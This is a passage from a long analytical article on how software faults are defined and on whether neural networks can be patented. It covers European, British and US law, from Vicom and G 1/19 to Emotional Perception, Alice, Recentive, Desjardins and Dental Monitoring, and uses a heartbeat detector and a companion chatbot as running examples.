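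For example, suppose a chip rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and then repeats the same step, for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add long lists of numbers in different orders. Two sound chips with identical weights can therefore give slightly different totals, and a heartbeat very close to the threshold may trigger an alarm on only one of them. Floridi and colleagues could say that the designers should have fixed the order of addition, but that would require designers to control details of the machine that most of them never see.

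### Faults in a trained network

The argument is harder to apply to trained networks. The claim that a copy always satisfies its design is informative only if there is a design to compare it with, and nobody writes a network's weights as instructions. *Informal Control Code Logic* (2010) distinguishes between code that compilers produce from written instructions and code that arises in other ways, such as machine learning, and reports that the second kind has been called "dark programs".

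Several things could count as the heartbeat network's design, but none is complete. If the weights are the design, the network satisfies it whatever the output, the same problem Kroes and Meijers found in defining function as a pairing of inputs and outputs. The training code may be free of errors even though the network it produces misses beats. The cardiologists' labels give the right answer only for the beats they examined. Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence applies especially here, because there may be no written rule for the beats outside the test.

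Turner's distinction between a specification and a description helps identify the standard that people use. Suppose the manufacturer advertises that the detector catches 95 percent of irregular beats, and a hospital finds that it catches fewer. The developers are treating the figure as a specification if they retrain the network, and as a description if they only correct the brochure.

Suppose two hospitals use identical copies. One keeps the chest sensor whose recordings the developers used for training, and its copy catches 950 of every 1,000 irregular beats. The other switches to a wrist sensor with a noisier signal, and its copy catches 800. Floridi and colleagues have a good reason to deny that the second copy dysfunctions, even though it does worse than another copy of the same type. If the hospitals exchanged copies, the poor results would stay with the wrist sensor, so neither copy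 is worse than the other.

But the designers may not have made a mistake. The wrist sensor may work as its maker intended, and the network may meet every requirement its developers were given. The problem comes from combining the two, so the assumption that software is self-contained fails here. In a summary of the article, de Haas (2025) writes that questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single clear answer.

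What counts as a fault then depends on what the manufacturer promised and could have foreseen. If the manual says that the network works with wrist sensors, every copy falls short of its specification and the fault is in the design. If the manual allows only the chest sensor, the hospital has departed from the use plan, though the manufacturer may still be at fault if it knew that hospitals were switching and gave no warning. If the manual does not mention sensors, the comparison that Floridi and colleagues use for side effects can be extended to poor performance, so that a detector is faulty if a comparable one would have handled the same signals. A fault in any of these senses may not be a defect in law.

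A single copy can also be faulty, for example if a corrupted download has changed some of its weights. An engineer can check for this by comparing the copy with the released version. If they match, replacing the copy will not help.

Even whether performance has fallen depends on the measure. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of irregular beats and wrongly flags 2 percent of regular ones. On a cardiac ward where 100 of every 1,000 beats are irregular, it raises 95 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms are right. Among healthy customers with 100 irregular beats in every 100,000, it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5 percent are right. The network is no more likely to misjudge a beat of either kind, but most of its alarms are now false. A specification that gives the two error rates would reflect this change only if it also named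 the intended patients.

Primiero has since given users a larger role. In 2024, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and Alessandro Buda argued that designers, users, sellers and policymakers all help determine what counts as correct use, and that new specifications can emerge from unplanned uses. This account suits the companion chatbot, whose written specification may be little more than a system prompt telling it to be supportive. If it supports a user's decision to stop taking necessary medicine, it has arguably followed the prompt, so calling that a fault requires a standard from outside the prompt, such as what users reasonably rely on the chatbot for or how a comparable chatbot would have replied.

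## Testing for a technical effect in European and British patent law

Publishing an invention before applying normally rules out a European patent, so the maker of a heartbeat detector has to think about patents before selling anything. The application's success can depend on whether it describes the detector's neural network as mathematics or as the part of a monitor that spots irregular heartbeats.

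### What Article 52 excludes

The European Patent Convention is the treaty under which the EPO grants patents, and British patent law follows it. Article 52(1) allows patents for inventions "in all fields of technology" if they are new, have an industrial use and involve an inventive step, meaning that they would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. Article 52(2) lists things that do not count as inventions:

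- discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods
- aesthetic creations
- ways of thinking something through, playing a game or running a business, and computer programs
- presentations of information

Article 52(3) limits the exclusion to these things "as such". Nearly every AI system involves something on the list, so whether it can be patented depends heavily on how those two words are interpreted.

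Suppose an inventor devises a new formula for the neuron in the heartbeat detector. They could try to claim the formula alone, a computer that calculates it, or a heart monitor that uses it to raise an alarm. (A claim is the sentence in a patent application that defines what the monopoly would cover.) Article 52 plainly excludes the formula alone. The dispute is over the computer. If "as such" means "and nothing else", the computer is an invention, because it is more than a formula. If the exclusion also covers a claim whose only new part is on the list, the computer is not an invention, because only the formula is new. The EPO eventually adopted the narrower exclusion, while English courts applied a version of the broader one until 2026.

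The items on the list are all abstract and intellectual and do not aim at any direct technical result, according to the European Patent Office's *Pedestrian simulation* (2021), a decision usually called G 1/19. An invention, by contrast, must have technical character. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest appeal body, declined to define "technical" so that the law could accommodate new technology. It did mention a definition from a German case of 1969, in which an invention methodically uses controllable natural forces to bring about a perceivable result.

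### From image filters to auctions

*Vicom* (T 208/84), decided in 1986, is the usual starting point. The applicant had found a quicker way to filter digital images, by passing a small grid of numbers over the picture repeatedly instead of a large grid once. The appeal board refused to allow a claim to filtering data but was willing to accept one to filtering images.

A mathematical method and a technical process can use the same arithmetic. Suppose five pixels in a row have brightness values of 10, 10, 40, 10 and 10, and each of the middle three is replaced with the average of itself and its two neighbours. All three become 20, which blurs the bright speck in the middle. If the five numbers were monthly sales figures, the averages would also be 20, but no image would change. The board reasoned that mathematics applied to numbers produces only more numbers, whereas a technical process that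 uses the same mathematics can change a physical entity. It counted an image stored as an electric signal as a physical entity.

Most software claims mix technical and non-technical features, and *Comvik* (T 641/00), decided in 2002, set out how to assess them. The EPO tests for an inventive step by finding the closest earlier technology, identifying what the invention adds and what technical problem this solves, and asking whether the solution was obvious. Under *Comvik*, only features that contribute to technical character can support an inventive step, and a commercial aim can be included in the problem as a requirement for the engineer to meet. The applicant had claimed a mobile phone system in which one SIM card carried two identities, so that users could separate the cost of work calls from that of private ones. Because the idea of separating the costs could not support an inventive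 step, the board assessed only the technical means of doing so, which it found obvious.

In *Hitachi* (T 258/03, 2004), the applicant claimed an online auction in which bidders sent in their desired and maximum prices beforehand and a server worked out the winner. The board held that any method involving technical means is an invention, and acknowledged that this would cover even writing with pen and paper. It still refused the patent because the applicant had dealt with network delays, which could disadvantage bidders in a live auction, by changing the auction's rules rather than by technical means.

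*Duns* (T 154/04), decided in 2006, concerned a method of estimating sales at shops that do not report their figures. The board refused the patent and summarised the case law in seven principles, labelled A to G. Under these principles, invention, novelty and inventive step are separate requirements, so deciding whether something is an invention does not require looking at earlier technology. A claim may consist mostly of non-technical features, but these count towards an inventive step only if they interact with the technical features to solve a technical problem.

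### What G 1/19 held about physical reality

Bentley Systems applied to patent a computer simulation of crowds moving through a building, which could help an architect check whether people would get out of a stadium in an emergency. The simulation gave each pedestrian a preferred speed and a personal space, and calculated each step using formulas for inconvenience and frustration. It took in and produced numbers, without measuring or controlling anything outside the computer. An appeal board asked the Enlarged Board whether such a simulation could solve a technical problem.

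The European Patent Office's Enlarged Board held that a computer simulation can solve a technical problem if it has a technical effect beyond simply running on a computer. The board said that a direct link with physical reality, such as a measurement going in or a control signal coming out, is enough in most cases but is not always necessary. A program can also have a technical effect inside the computer, for example by making better use of storage or bandwidth.

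Effects that occur later, when someone uses the output, count only under certain conditions. Data that a program has specifically adapted for controlling a device can qualify, because using the data as intended necessarily produces the effect. An earlier board had allowed a claim to a sequence of defibrillation pulses, which the Enlarged Board compared to such control signals. But a calculated result, such as the predicted movement of a crowd, is normally just data, which an architect could use to redesign a staircase or a sociologist could use in a lecture. A claim that covers both uses fails because the technical effect does not extend across substantially the whole scope of the claim.

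Whether the simulated system is technical also makes little difference. The Enlarged Board suggested that a simulation of the weather, which is not a technical system, might contribute to an inventive step, while a simulated billiard ball in a computer game might not. The board regarded measurements, however, as technical regardless of how the results are used, because they begin with an interaction with the physical world. This includes indirect measurements that need a lot of computing, which helps the case for a neural network that infers the state of a heart from electrical signals on the skin.

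### A network without a purpose and a purpose without data

In T 702/20, decided in November 2022, a European Patent Office appeal board considered Mitsubishi's claim to a neural network in which many of the usual connections between neurons were missing. A scheme borrowed from error-correcting codes determined which connections remained. The claim specified this structure but no technical task for the network. Mitsubishi pointed out that fewer connections mean less storage and less calculation. The board replied that the smaller network was a different network and might not learn the same things. For example, a network with a single neuron needs very little storage but cannot learn anything complicated. Saving storage counts as a technical improvement only if the network still does a comparable job, and the board could not judge that without knowing the job. It refused the patent, although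 it accepted that networks can be useful technical tools when the applicant sufficiently specifies the task and the training data.

The application in T 161/18, decided in May 2020, had a clear purpose, which was to use a pressure curve measured on an outer part of the body, such as an arm, to calculate how much blood the heart pumps. A neural network converted this curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. But the application described the training data only in general terms, as covering patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. It did not specify which data were suitable or provide any data set.

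Article 83 of the Convention requires an application to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The board held that a skilled person could not train the network from this description, so the application failed despite its medical purpose. The board also found no inventive step, partly because nothing in the claim adapted the network specifically to the task.

An applicant who patents a trained network must therefore tell the public how to train it. Under the EPO's examination guidelines, the applicant must disclose only the characteristics of the training data that a skilled person needs to reproduce the technical effect, and generally not the data set itself. The maker of the heartbeat detector might have to disclose what sensor made the recordings, how cardiologists labelled them and what share of the beats was irregular. It cannot add missing details after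 filing. Kampmann and Maidl (2026), in *Shedding light on the black box*, identify six appeal decisions that show the minimum an AI application must disclose, and note that some applicants fall spectacularly short. A company that wants to keep its training methods secret may be better off without a patent.

### Emotional Perception in the British courts

While the EPO was developing this approach, British examiners were following *Aerotel*, a 2006 Court of Appeal judgment. They had to work out what the claim means, identify what the inventor has really added to human knowledge, ask whether that addition falls entirely within the excluded list, and check that it is technical. Under *Aerotel*, a new music track on an ordinary CD player is not an invention, because only the music is new. The Court of Appeal thought the EPO's approach would accept such a claim as an invention, and called the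 EPO's practice of later treating excluded matter as already known "not intellectually honest".

The UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) used the *Aerotel* steps in 2022 when it first refused a patent for the music recommender. The patent attorney firm Keltie reports that the hearing officer, the senior official who decides disputed applications, dropped an objection that the network was a mathematical method, because its use in a recommendation engine was specific enough. But the hearing officer still found the invention was a computer program as such.

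The High Court reversed this decision in 2023. The UKIPO's lawyers had conceded that a network built as a physical circuit has no program, because it does not carry out instructions given by a person. The judge thought the same was true of a network running as software, because its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer. In 2024 the Court of Appeal restored the refusal, treating the network as a machine and its weights as the program.

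In its judgment of 11 February 2026, the UK Supreme Court agreed that a program was involved but disagreed that the network was a machine. It treated the network as an abstract set of instructions to whatever computer runs it, and therefore as a program, partly because the same network can run on different kinds of hardware. The court counted everything that shapes the output as part of the program: the weights and biases, the number and arrangement of the neurons, and their activation functions.

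The company argued that a network has no list of commands, and the professional bodies that intervened argued that its weights are merely data. The court replied that programs need not consist of "if X, then Y" statements, and that computers often work in parallel. It considered it irrelevant that training had set the weights, because programmers commonly use one program, such as a compiler, to write another. It also considered it irrelevant that nobody could predict the weights in advance, because the starting network, the training data and the training procedure fully determine them, a point it adopted from T 702/20.

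Yet the company won its appeal. The court abandoned *Aerotel*, reasoning that British courts should normally follow the EPO's settled reading of the Convention. It also thought the EPO's criticism had force: the *Aerotel* test decided whether something was an invention under Article 52(2) by looking at what was new about it, which the Convention treats as a separate question. Under the EPO's approach, the recommender was clearly an invention, because the network could run only on hardware and the claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. Although the network was a program, the claimed system was therefore not a program "as such".

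The court sent the application back to the UKIPO to decide which features contribute to the invention's technical character, and whether those features are new and inventive. It declined to decide these questions itself because the lawyers had argued the whole case under *Aerotel*, and it did not want to set a binding precedent without hearing proper argument.

### The three steps and a marine gauge

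Examiners received their instructions on 14 July 2026, in UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026). The notice sets out three steps:

1. **Hardware test:** decide whether the claim involves any technical means, such as a computer. If it does, it is to an invention.
2. **Filter:** identify which features contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole.
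3. **Novelty and inventive step:** decide whether the invention is new, then whether it is inventive, counting only the features that passed the filter.

The filter keeps features that help solve the technical problem, whether or not they are technical on their own. In a heart monitor that detects irregular beats, the sensor is technical and passes because it contributes to the detection. A clock on the same monitor is also technical, but the filter removes it if it plays no part in detecting the beats. The arithmetic of the monitor's neural network is non-technical on its own but passes if it helps detect them. The wording of a greeting on the screen is non-technical and does not pass, because it contributes nothing to the detection.

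To assess inventive step, Britain keeps its own method, named after the *Pozzoli* case. The examiner identifies the skilled person and what that person would know, works out the inventive concept, lists the differences from earlier technology, and asks whether those differences would have been obvious. If the only differences are features that the filter has removed, the examiner must object that there is no inventive step.

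Two weeks later, a hearing officer applied the new approach to a gauge for boats. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *UKIPO issues first decision following change in software patentability*, describes this decision as the first of its kind since the Supreme Court's ruling. The applicant, FLIR Belgium, makes maritime sensors. Its gauge shows only the part of a dial that contains the current reading, such as the wind speed, and moves to another part when the reading crosses a threshold. A short delay stops the display from flickering when the reading hovers near the threshold.

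The examiner had accepted that the claim passed the hardware test but filtered out most of what made the gauge distinctive. In the examiner's view, choosing which part of a dial to show was just a way of presenting information. In *BL O/0673/26*, the hearing officer (Dowell, 2026) divided the claim into 16 features and removed only three of them entirely.

| Feature of the gauge | Result of the filter | Dowell's reason |
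|---|---|---|
| (a), (c), (d), (i), (j): a computer draws the dial, takes readings from sensors and compares them with a threshold | Kept | These features depend on sensor data, which the system uses to display navigation information |
| (b), (g): the dial has segments, each covering a range of values | Kept for the time being | At least some of the segment features are linked to the current reading |
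| (e), (m): the display shows the segment containing the current reading | Kept | Same link to the sensor data |
| (h), (o): the display hides at least part of another segment | Kept for the time being | EPO decisions on displays point in different directions |
| (k): the display waits for a set time before switching | Kept | Preventing flicker makes the gauge easier to read and reduces distraction |
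| (l): the display pans from one segment to the next | Removed | Nobody had argued that panning was more than visually appealing |
| (f), (n): the centre of the dial stays in view | Removed | This is a detail of presentation |
| (p): the drawing and panning work together to keep the current reading and the centre in view | Kept in part | It combines features of both kinds |

The examiner and Dowell disagreed most clearly about the delay. The examiner thought avoiding rapid fluctuations had only a visual benefit, and cited a decision about a display that helped surgeons choose where to stimulate a patient's brain as authority that making information easier to take in is not a technical effect. Dowell relied on an EPO decision about a car navigation system that stopped showing adverts as the driver approached a junction. The EPO board had accepted that this reduced distraction and made driving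 safer.

Dowell then turned to inventive step. An earlier patent application described a wind gauge with two views. The gauge switched from the first view to the second when the wind angle rose to 140 degrees, and switched back when it fell to 40 degrees. This gap between the thresholds also prevented flicker. Because the earlier gauge already showed one part of the dial and hid another, the uncertainty about whether hiding a segment is technical no longer affected the result. The remaining difference was that FLIR's gauge waited for a set time. Dowell sent the application back to the examiner to decide whether that was obvious, and advised the examiner to consider the panning too, in case the filter had wrongly removed it.

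The decision was more generous to FLIR than the examiner's report, and Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course for computer implemented inventions* (2026) describes it as discarding much of the examiner's analysis. But it only got FLIR as far as the question of obviousness. Some of FLIR's best arguments also did not match its claim. FLIR stressed that its gauge enlarged the relevant part of the dial, but the claim required only that another part be hidden. Dowell noted that FLIR could amend the claim to add the enlargement.

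### The music recommender after the Supreme Court

The UKIPO had meanwhile re-examined the recommender. D Young & Co's *Navigating the post-Aerotel landscape* describes a report of 27 March 2026 in which the examiner applied the filter in two ways. One was to filter the whole claim before looking at earlier technology. The examiner removed the recommendations, the neural network and the training method, leaving a processor, memory, a communications network and a user's device. An earlier Apple patent application described a comparable system, and the examiner considered any differences non-technical.

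The other way was to compare the full claim with the Apple application and then filter the differences. The differences were the network, its training and the identification of tracks with similar meanings for listeners. The examiner found none of them technical, so the result was the same. A further report on 28 May also found no inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues*. By October the UKIPO had refused the patent again, according to World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’*.

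The case for the patent starts from the network's use of measurable properties of sound. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO* suggests that this arguably makes it resemble speech recognition or image analysis, which are familiar technical fields. At a hearing, the UKIPO tested the argument with the example of an automated loan officer, a similar network that would use applicants' past financial applications and court judgments against them to decide who should get a loan. If the network's design were enough to make the recommender technical, it would seem to make the loan officer technical as well.

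*Vicom* offers a way to separate these cases because it distinguished an image from other data even though the calculation was the same. A sound recording is closer to an image than a credit history is. But *Vicom*'s filter changed the image, while the recommender changes only which track a listener hears next. G 1/19 cites an earlier case in which the board held that a phone's selection of shops for a customer to visit was not a technical effect.

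Speech recognition is harder to distinguish, because it also leaves the recording unchanged and produces something meaningful to people. The best answer is probably that an engineer can check whether the system has correctly identified the words a speaker said, whereas whether two tracks feel alike depends on the listener. The Court of Appeal had taken a similar view in 2024, when it treated the similarity between tracks as subjective and the improvement in recommendations as non-technical. Still, the company trained its network to match distances calculated from listeners' descriptions, and anyone can measure how closely it does so. The refusal therefore rests on the purpose of the calculation, not on any imprecision.

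The developers could have a stronger case for a different invention in the same recommender, such as a way to search the track database using half the memory, because they could rely on an effect inside the computer. After T 702/20, they would also need to show that the search still found suitable tracks.

### The heartbeat detector and the companion chatbot

The heartbeat detector passes the hardware test because it has a sensor and a processor. At the filter, an examiner could describe its technical character as detecting irregular heartbeats from an electrical signal. The sensor, network and alarm all contribute to this, as would a training method that reduces missed beats, even though the method alone is mathematical. A British case about electricity generators, *General Electric* (O/029/19), gives some support for this. Mathys & Squire (2026) report that the software analysed sensor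 data to find faults, and that the hearing officer held it to be more than a computer program as such. The hearing officer applied *Aerotel* rather than the new steps, so the case is only a useful comparison.

The detector may still lack an inventive step, because heart monitors with neural networks are decades old. Its maker needs a non-obvious difference from them, such as a new way of recognising irregular beats in the noisy signal from a wrist sensor. The application must explain how to train the network to do this. The maker should also claim the monitor rather than a procedure carried out on the patient, because Article 53 of the Convention bars patents on diagnostic methods practised on the body but allows them on devices.

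A claim to "a network for classifying a series of measurements" would cover share prices as well as heartbeats. Under G 1/19, the applicant could not then rely on detecting heartbeats as the technical effect, because much of what the claim covers would not do that. The functional description has to appear in the claim, where it limits the monopoly, and mentioning heartbeats only in the introduction is not enough.

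If the insurer tried to patent its premium calculator, the sensor and the signal analysis could pass the filter, because measuring customers' heartbeats is technical whatever the insurer does with the results. Turning the results into a premium would not pass, because it is a business method. Since the detector already exists, the insurer would probably have nothing new that passes the filter.

The companion chatbot also passes the hardware test, because it runs on a server and sends replies to a phone. The filter would then exclude most of its distinctive features. Its warm personality, memory for the user's birthday and comforting replies concern the content of information and its effect on the user's feelings. A better system prompt would probably be excluded too. In the FLIR decision, the easier display reduced a sailor's distraction, helped someone operate a vehicle and depended on readings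 from the vehicle's sensors. The developer might argue that comforting someone is as real an effect as reducing distraction, but it neither helps anyone operate a vehicle nor depends on a vehicle's sensors.

The developer has a better chance of patenting the technology that runs the chatbot. Suppose it finds a way to store each of eight billion weights in three bits instead of 16. The file shrinks from 16 gigabytes to three, which might allow the chatbot to run on a phone. G 1/19 recognises better use of storage as a technical effect, provided the replies remain about as good. The product can therefore contain a patentable compression method even if the chatbot's personality is unpatentable and is all that customers pay for.

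### Whether mentioning a computer should be enough

Critics have long complained that the hardware test excludes almost nothing. A claim to the single-neuron formula fails the test, but passes if the words "carried out by a computer" are added. In the UK Supreme Court, the UKIPO called the test little more than "window-dressing", since any competent drafter can mention some hardware. The test is indeed easy to pass, and the court itself called it a "very low" hurdle.

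The EPO answers that the filter screens out non-technical features after a claim passes the hardware test. At that step, the examiner asks what the neuron formula contributes to solving a technical problem. If the claim mentions no use for the formula, only the computer is left, and a computer is not new. A claim to an ordinary book containing a new story fails for the same reason. The recommender's history supports this answer, because the whole system passed the hardware test and the filter then removed everything that might have earned it a patent. The UKIPO told the Supreme Court that nobody had shown it a case in which abandoning *Aerotel* would change the result. The court replied that applying the law correctly did not depend on showing that any result would change.

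Examiners applying *Aerotel*, however, judged an inventor's contribution as a whole, while under the filter they examine each feature and can give credit to mathematics that helps solve a technical problem. They must also now compare a claim with earlier technology before refusing it, unless the claim contains no technical means. This takes more work, but it gives the applicant a specific earlier document to argue about. FLIR had spent almost two years answering objections that its gauge was excluded matter, and now has to answer a narrower question about a time delay.

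A more serious weakness is that the filter's result depends on how someone describes the technical character of the invention "as a whole". The FLIR examiner described the invention in that case as updating navigation information from sensor readings, and treated the choice of segment as incidental. Dowell treated that choice as part of using the readings. Similarly, describing the recommender's network as "suggesting music people will like" makes it look commercial, while describing it as "placing recordings by their measured acoustic properties" makes it look like signal processing. Both descriptions are true, and the filter has no rule for choosing between them.

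British guidance has not yet settled the matter. The Supreme Court suggested that an examiner might begin with the inventive concept from *Pozzoli*, but left other methods open. Leach, in *Emotional Perception vs Inventive Step*, calls the fit between the EPO's filter and the British test for inventive step a "loose thread". Marks & Clerk, in *Rewriting the rules*, criticises the July notice for giving no British examples and for referring examiners to EPO guidelines that do not bind them. An applicant can reduce the uncertainty by writing the technical purpose into the claim, linking each unusual feature to that purpose, and providing evidence that the feature has the promised effect. The maker of the heartbeat detector can do this without changing the product, but the chatbot's personality may have no technical purpose to include.

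## Testing for an abstract idea in United States patent law

Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". American patent law does not test whether an invention is technical, and section 101, unlike the European Patent Convention, lists no exclusions. Judges have added three: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas.

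American judges' main worry was that someone who owned a basic idea could stop everyone else from building on it, even in ways the owner had never thought of. Lawyers call this pre-emption. An American judge therefore asks whether a patent would keep others from using an idea, while a European examiner asks what kind of problem the invention solves. The Supreme Court has never defined "abstract idea", so judges mostly compare each new claim with claims from earlier cases.

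### A formula, an alarm limit and a rubber press

The inventors in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) tried to patent a method for converting numbers from one computer code to another. The first code stores each decimal digit separately, so 53 becomes 0101 for the 5 and 0011 for the 3. The second, ordinary binary, represents the whole number as 110101. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the conversion had no substantial use except on a computer, so a patent on it would in practice have been a patent on the algorithm itself.

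*Parker v. Flook* (1978) concerned alarms in plants that process hydrocarbons. An alarm sounds when a reading such as temperature passes a limit, and the inventor's formula kept moving the limit as normal conditions changed:

new limit = (1 − F) × old base + F × latest reading + K

F is a number between 0 and 1, and K is a safety margin. If the old base is 200 degrees, the latest reading is 210, F is 0.1 and K is 20, the new alarm limit is 180 + 21 + 20 = 221 degrees. The claim left other industries free to use the formula, but the Court still rejected the claim. It treated the formula as if it were already known and found nothing inventive in the rest of the claim. Adjusting the alarm limit did not make the claim patentable, because a competent drafter could add some final step to almost any formula.

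Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court upheld a claim to a method of curing rubber. Manufacturers had an equation for how long rubber should stay in a hot mould, but they had trouble measuring the temperature inside a closed press, so they often took the rubber out too early or too late. The claimed process measured the temperature constantly, recalculated the time on a computer and opened the press at the right moment. Five of the nine justices held that the process, considered as a whole, was an industrial one, and that the newness of its individual steps did not affect its eligibility for a patent.

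*Flook* and *Diehr* are hard to reconcile because both inventions put readings from an industrial plant through a formula. The clearest difference is that Flook's claim ended with a new number and Diehr's with cured rubber. A claim to a heart monitor that sounds an alarm falls somewhere between them.

### The two steps of *Alice*

The current test comes from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). The patents covered a computerised go-between that kept running records of two traders' accounts and let through only the trades both could afford. The Supreme Court asked two questions:

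1. Is the claim "directed to" an abstract idea, or to another of the judge-made exclusions?
2. If it is, does anything else in the claim supply an "inventive concept", so that the patent amounts to significantly more than a patent on the idea itself?

In *Alice*, settling trades through an intermediary was an old commercial practice, and using an ordinary computer to do it added nothing inventive. Including a phone or server in a claim is enough to pass the European hardware test, but it does not make an abstract idea eligible for a patent under *Alice* if the device only does what phones and servers normally do.

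Two 2016 decisions of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears nearly all American patent appeals, kept *Alice* from ruling out patents on most software. *Enfish v. Microsoft* concerned a database that stored its data in a single table that also defined its own columns. The court found that the claims were directed to an improvement in how the computer worked, and so not to an abstract idea. It reasoned that software can improve computer technology just as hardware can.

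The invention in *McRO v. Bandai Namco* animated the lips and faces of 3-D characters in time with speech. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the claims set out particular rules for how far to change the shape of the face, based on sequences of speech sounds and their timing. Animators had previously used their own judgment. The invention automated their job by a different process, and the patent left competitors free to use other kinds of rules.

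### Three machine learning cases

Recentive Analytics owned patents on two uses of machine learning in broadcasting. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *A Case of First Impression on Machine Learning and 101*, one group of patents covered producing an optimised schedule of events and revising it when the data changed. The other covered network maps, which determine what each television station shows in its area at a given time. Recentive sued Fox, and the trial court dismissed the case before the parties gathered evidence.

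The Federal Circuit agreed in April 2025, in its first ruling on whether machine learning claims like these are eligible. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* gives the reasons. Recentive conceded that it had not claimed a specific method of improving the algorithm, and neither the claims nor the description explained how any improvement was achieved. Doing a human task faster did not make the claims eligible. The court limited its holding to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing improvements to the models, and said machine learning might well lead to eligible inventions.

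In *Ex parte Desjardins*, Squires (2025) considered, for the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a DeepMind application that did concern the model. Networks that learn a new task often lose their ability to do an old one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how important each weight is to the first task, then trains the network on the second task with a penalty based on those estimates. One simple penalty multiplies a weight's importance by the square of its change. If two weights with importance 10 and 0.1 each change by 0.5, the penalties are 2.5 and 0.025, so training mostly changes the weight that is less important to the first task.

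In March 2025 the USPTO's appeal board, on its own initiative, rejected the claims as mathematics run on generic computer parts. Squires, the office's new director, led the panel that overturned this rejection in September. He accepted that the claim "recites" an abstract idea, because it includes a probability calculation, but held that the claim as a whole is not "directed to" that idea. The claimed method improves how the model itself operates, by letting one network learn several tasks while using less storage. DeepMind still had no patent, because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness.

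The third case again concerned an application of AI. People who straighten their teeth with clear plastic aligners need regular checks that each aligner still fits. Dental Monitoring patented a method in which the patient takes a photo with a phone and a neural network estimates the gap between a tooth and the aligner. The narrower claim at issue, claim 14, also required training the network on more than 1,000 images of other patients wearing aligners, with the gap recorded for the teeth shown.

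On 7 July, a Federal Circuit panel found the claim in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* ineligible (Lourie, 2026). Writing for the panel, Lourie described the claim at the first step as directed to collecting and analysing image information with a deep learning device. Training on a particular set of images did not change this, because such training is "incident to the very nature of machine learning", a phrase from *Recentive*. The company argued that its method was more precise than an orthodontist and so advanced orthodontic technology itself. Lourie replied that nothing in the claim required more precision than orthodontists already achieve.

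At the second step, the patent's description counted against it because it listed suitable well-known networks, including some from Google and Microsoft. The company also argued that using deep learning to guide orthodontic treatment was unconventional. Lourie considered this irrelevant because an inventive concept must add something to the abstract idea, and an unconventional use of a generic network did not.

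### The patent office and the court pull apart

These decisions are formally compatible, because DeepMind claimed a better way to train a model, while Recentive and Dental Monitoring claimed uses for existing ones. The disagreement is over how closely to read a claim and how much to rely on Section 101. Squires warned examiners against judging claims at "such a high level of generality", and the Federal Circuit described the dental claim in one line, at about that level of generality. Squires also wrote that examination should focus on the rules on novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure. The court decided the dental claims under Section 101 alone and did not reach Align's objection under the disclosure rules.

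The USPTO made *Desjardins* precedential on 4 November 2025, so examiners must follow its reasoning (Crowell & Moring, *More Than Math*). A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added the decision to the examiners' manual. Examiners may no longer dismiss part of a claim as a "generic computer component" without considering whether it improves the technology. An applicant still has to describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce the improvement.

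None of this binds the Federal Circuit, which decides eligibility for itself. A company can therefore obtain a patent from a sympathetic examiner and lose it years later when it sues for infringement. In February 2026 the court overturned a $2.5 million verdict against Netflix by finding streaming patents ineligible (Bloomberg Law, *Netflix Wipes Out GoTV’s $2.5 Million Patent Verdict on Appeal*, 2026). Later panels need not follow *Dental Monitoring*, which is nonprecedential, but *Recentive* is binding precedent.

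The Supreme Court has declined to review the Federal Circuit's approach. On 8 December 2025 it refused to hear Recentive's appeal, which asked whether applications of machine learning are ineligible as a category unless they improve the underlying model. In May 2026 it refused to hear an appeal by USAA, a financial company that had lost verdicts worth $222.9 million over cheque-scanning patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026). USAA had complained that courts have "no principled way" of identifying an abstract idea. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the Court refused two more petitions about computer-related inventions on 16 November. These refusals leave *Alice* as the test and the Federal Circuit as the court that decides what it means for machine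 learning, but they do not mean that the justices agree with the Federal Circuit.

### The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act

Congress could change the test by statute. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons sponsor, would replace the judge-made exclusions with a fixed list. The list would include a mathematical formula on its own and processes that are substantially economic, social or artistic, except those that people could not practically perform without a machine. The rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure would not change.

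The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on 14 July 2026, a week after the dental decision, and the bill was still pending on 4 August, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In *Testimony of Andrei Iancu* (2026), Iancu, a former director of the USPTO, urged the committee to pass the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) and called the need urgent. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Is the 4th Time a Charm?* that other witnesses argued that American innovation is thriving without reform. Groups representing startups and independent software developers opposed the bill in EFF's *Strong Opposition to the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA)* (2026). Some senators worried about the bill's effect on healthcare costs.

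Under the bill, the dental claim would probably be eligible under Section 101, because a method of measuring the fit of an aligner is neither a bare formula nor a business process. A court would then have to decide whether the method was obvious, much as a European examiner would.

### The dental claim under the European steps

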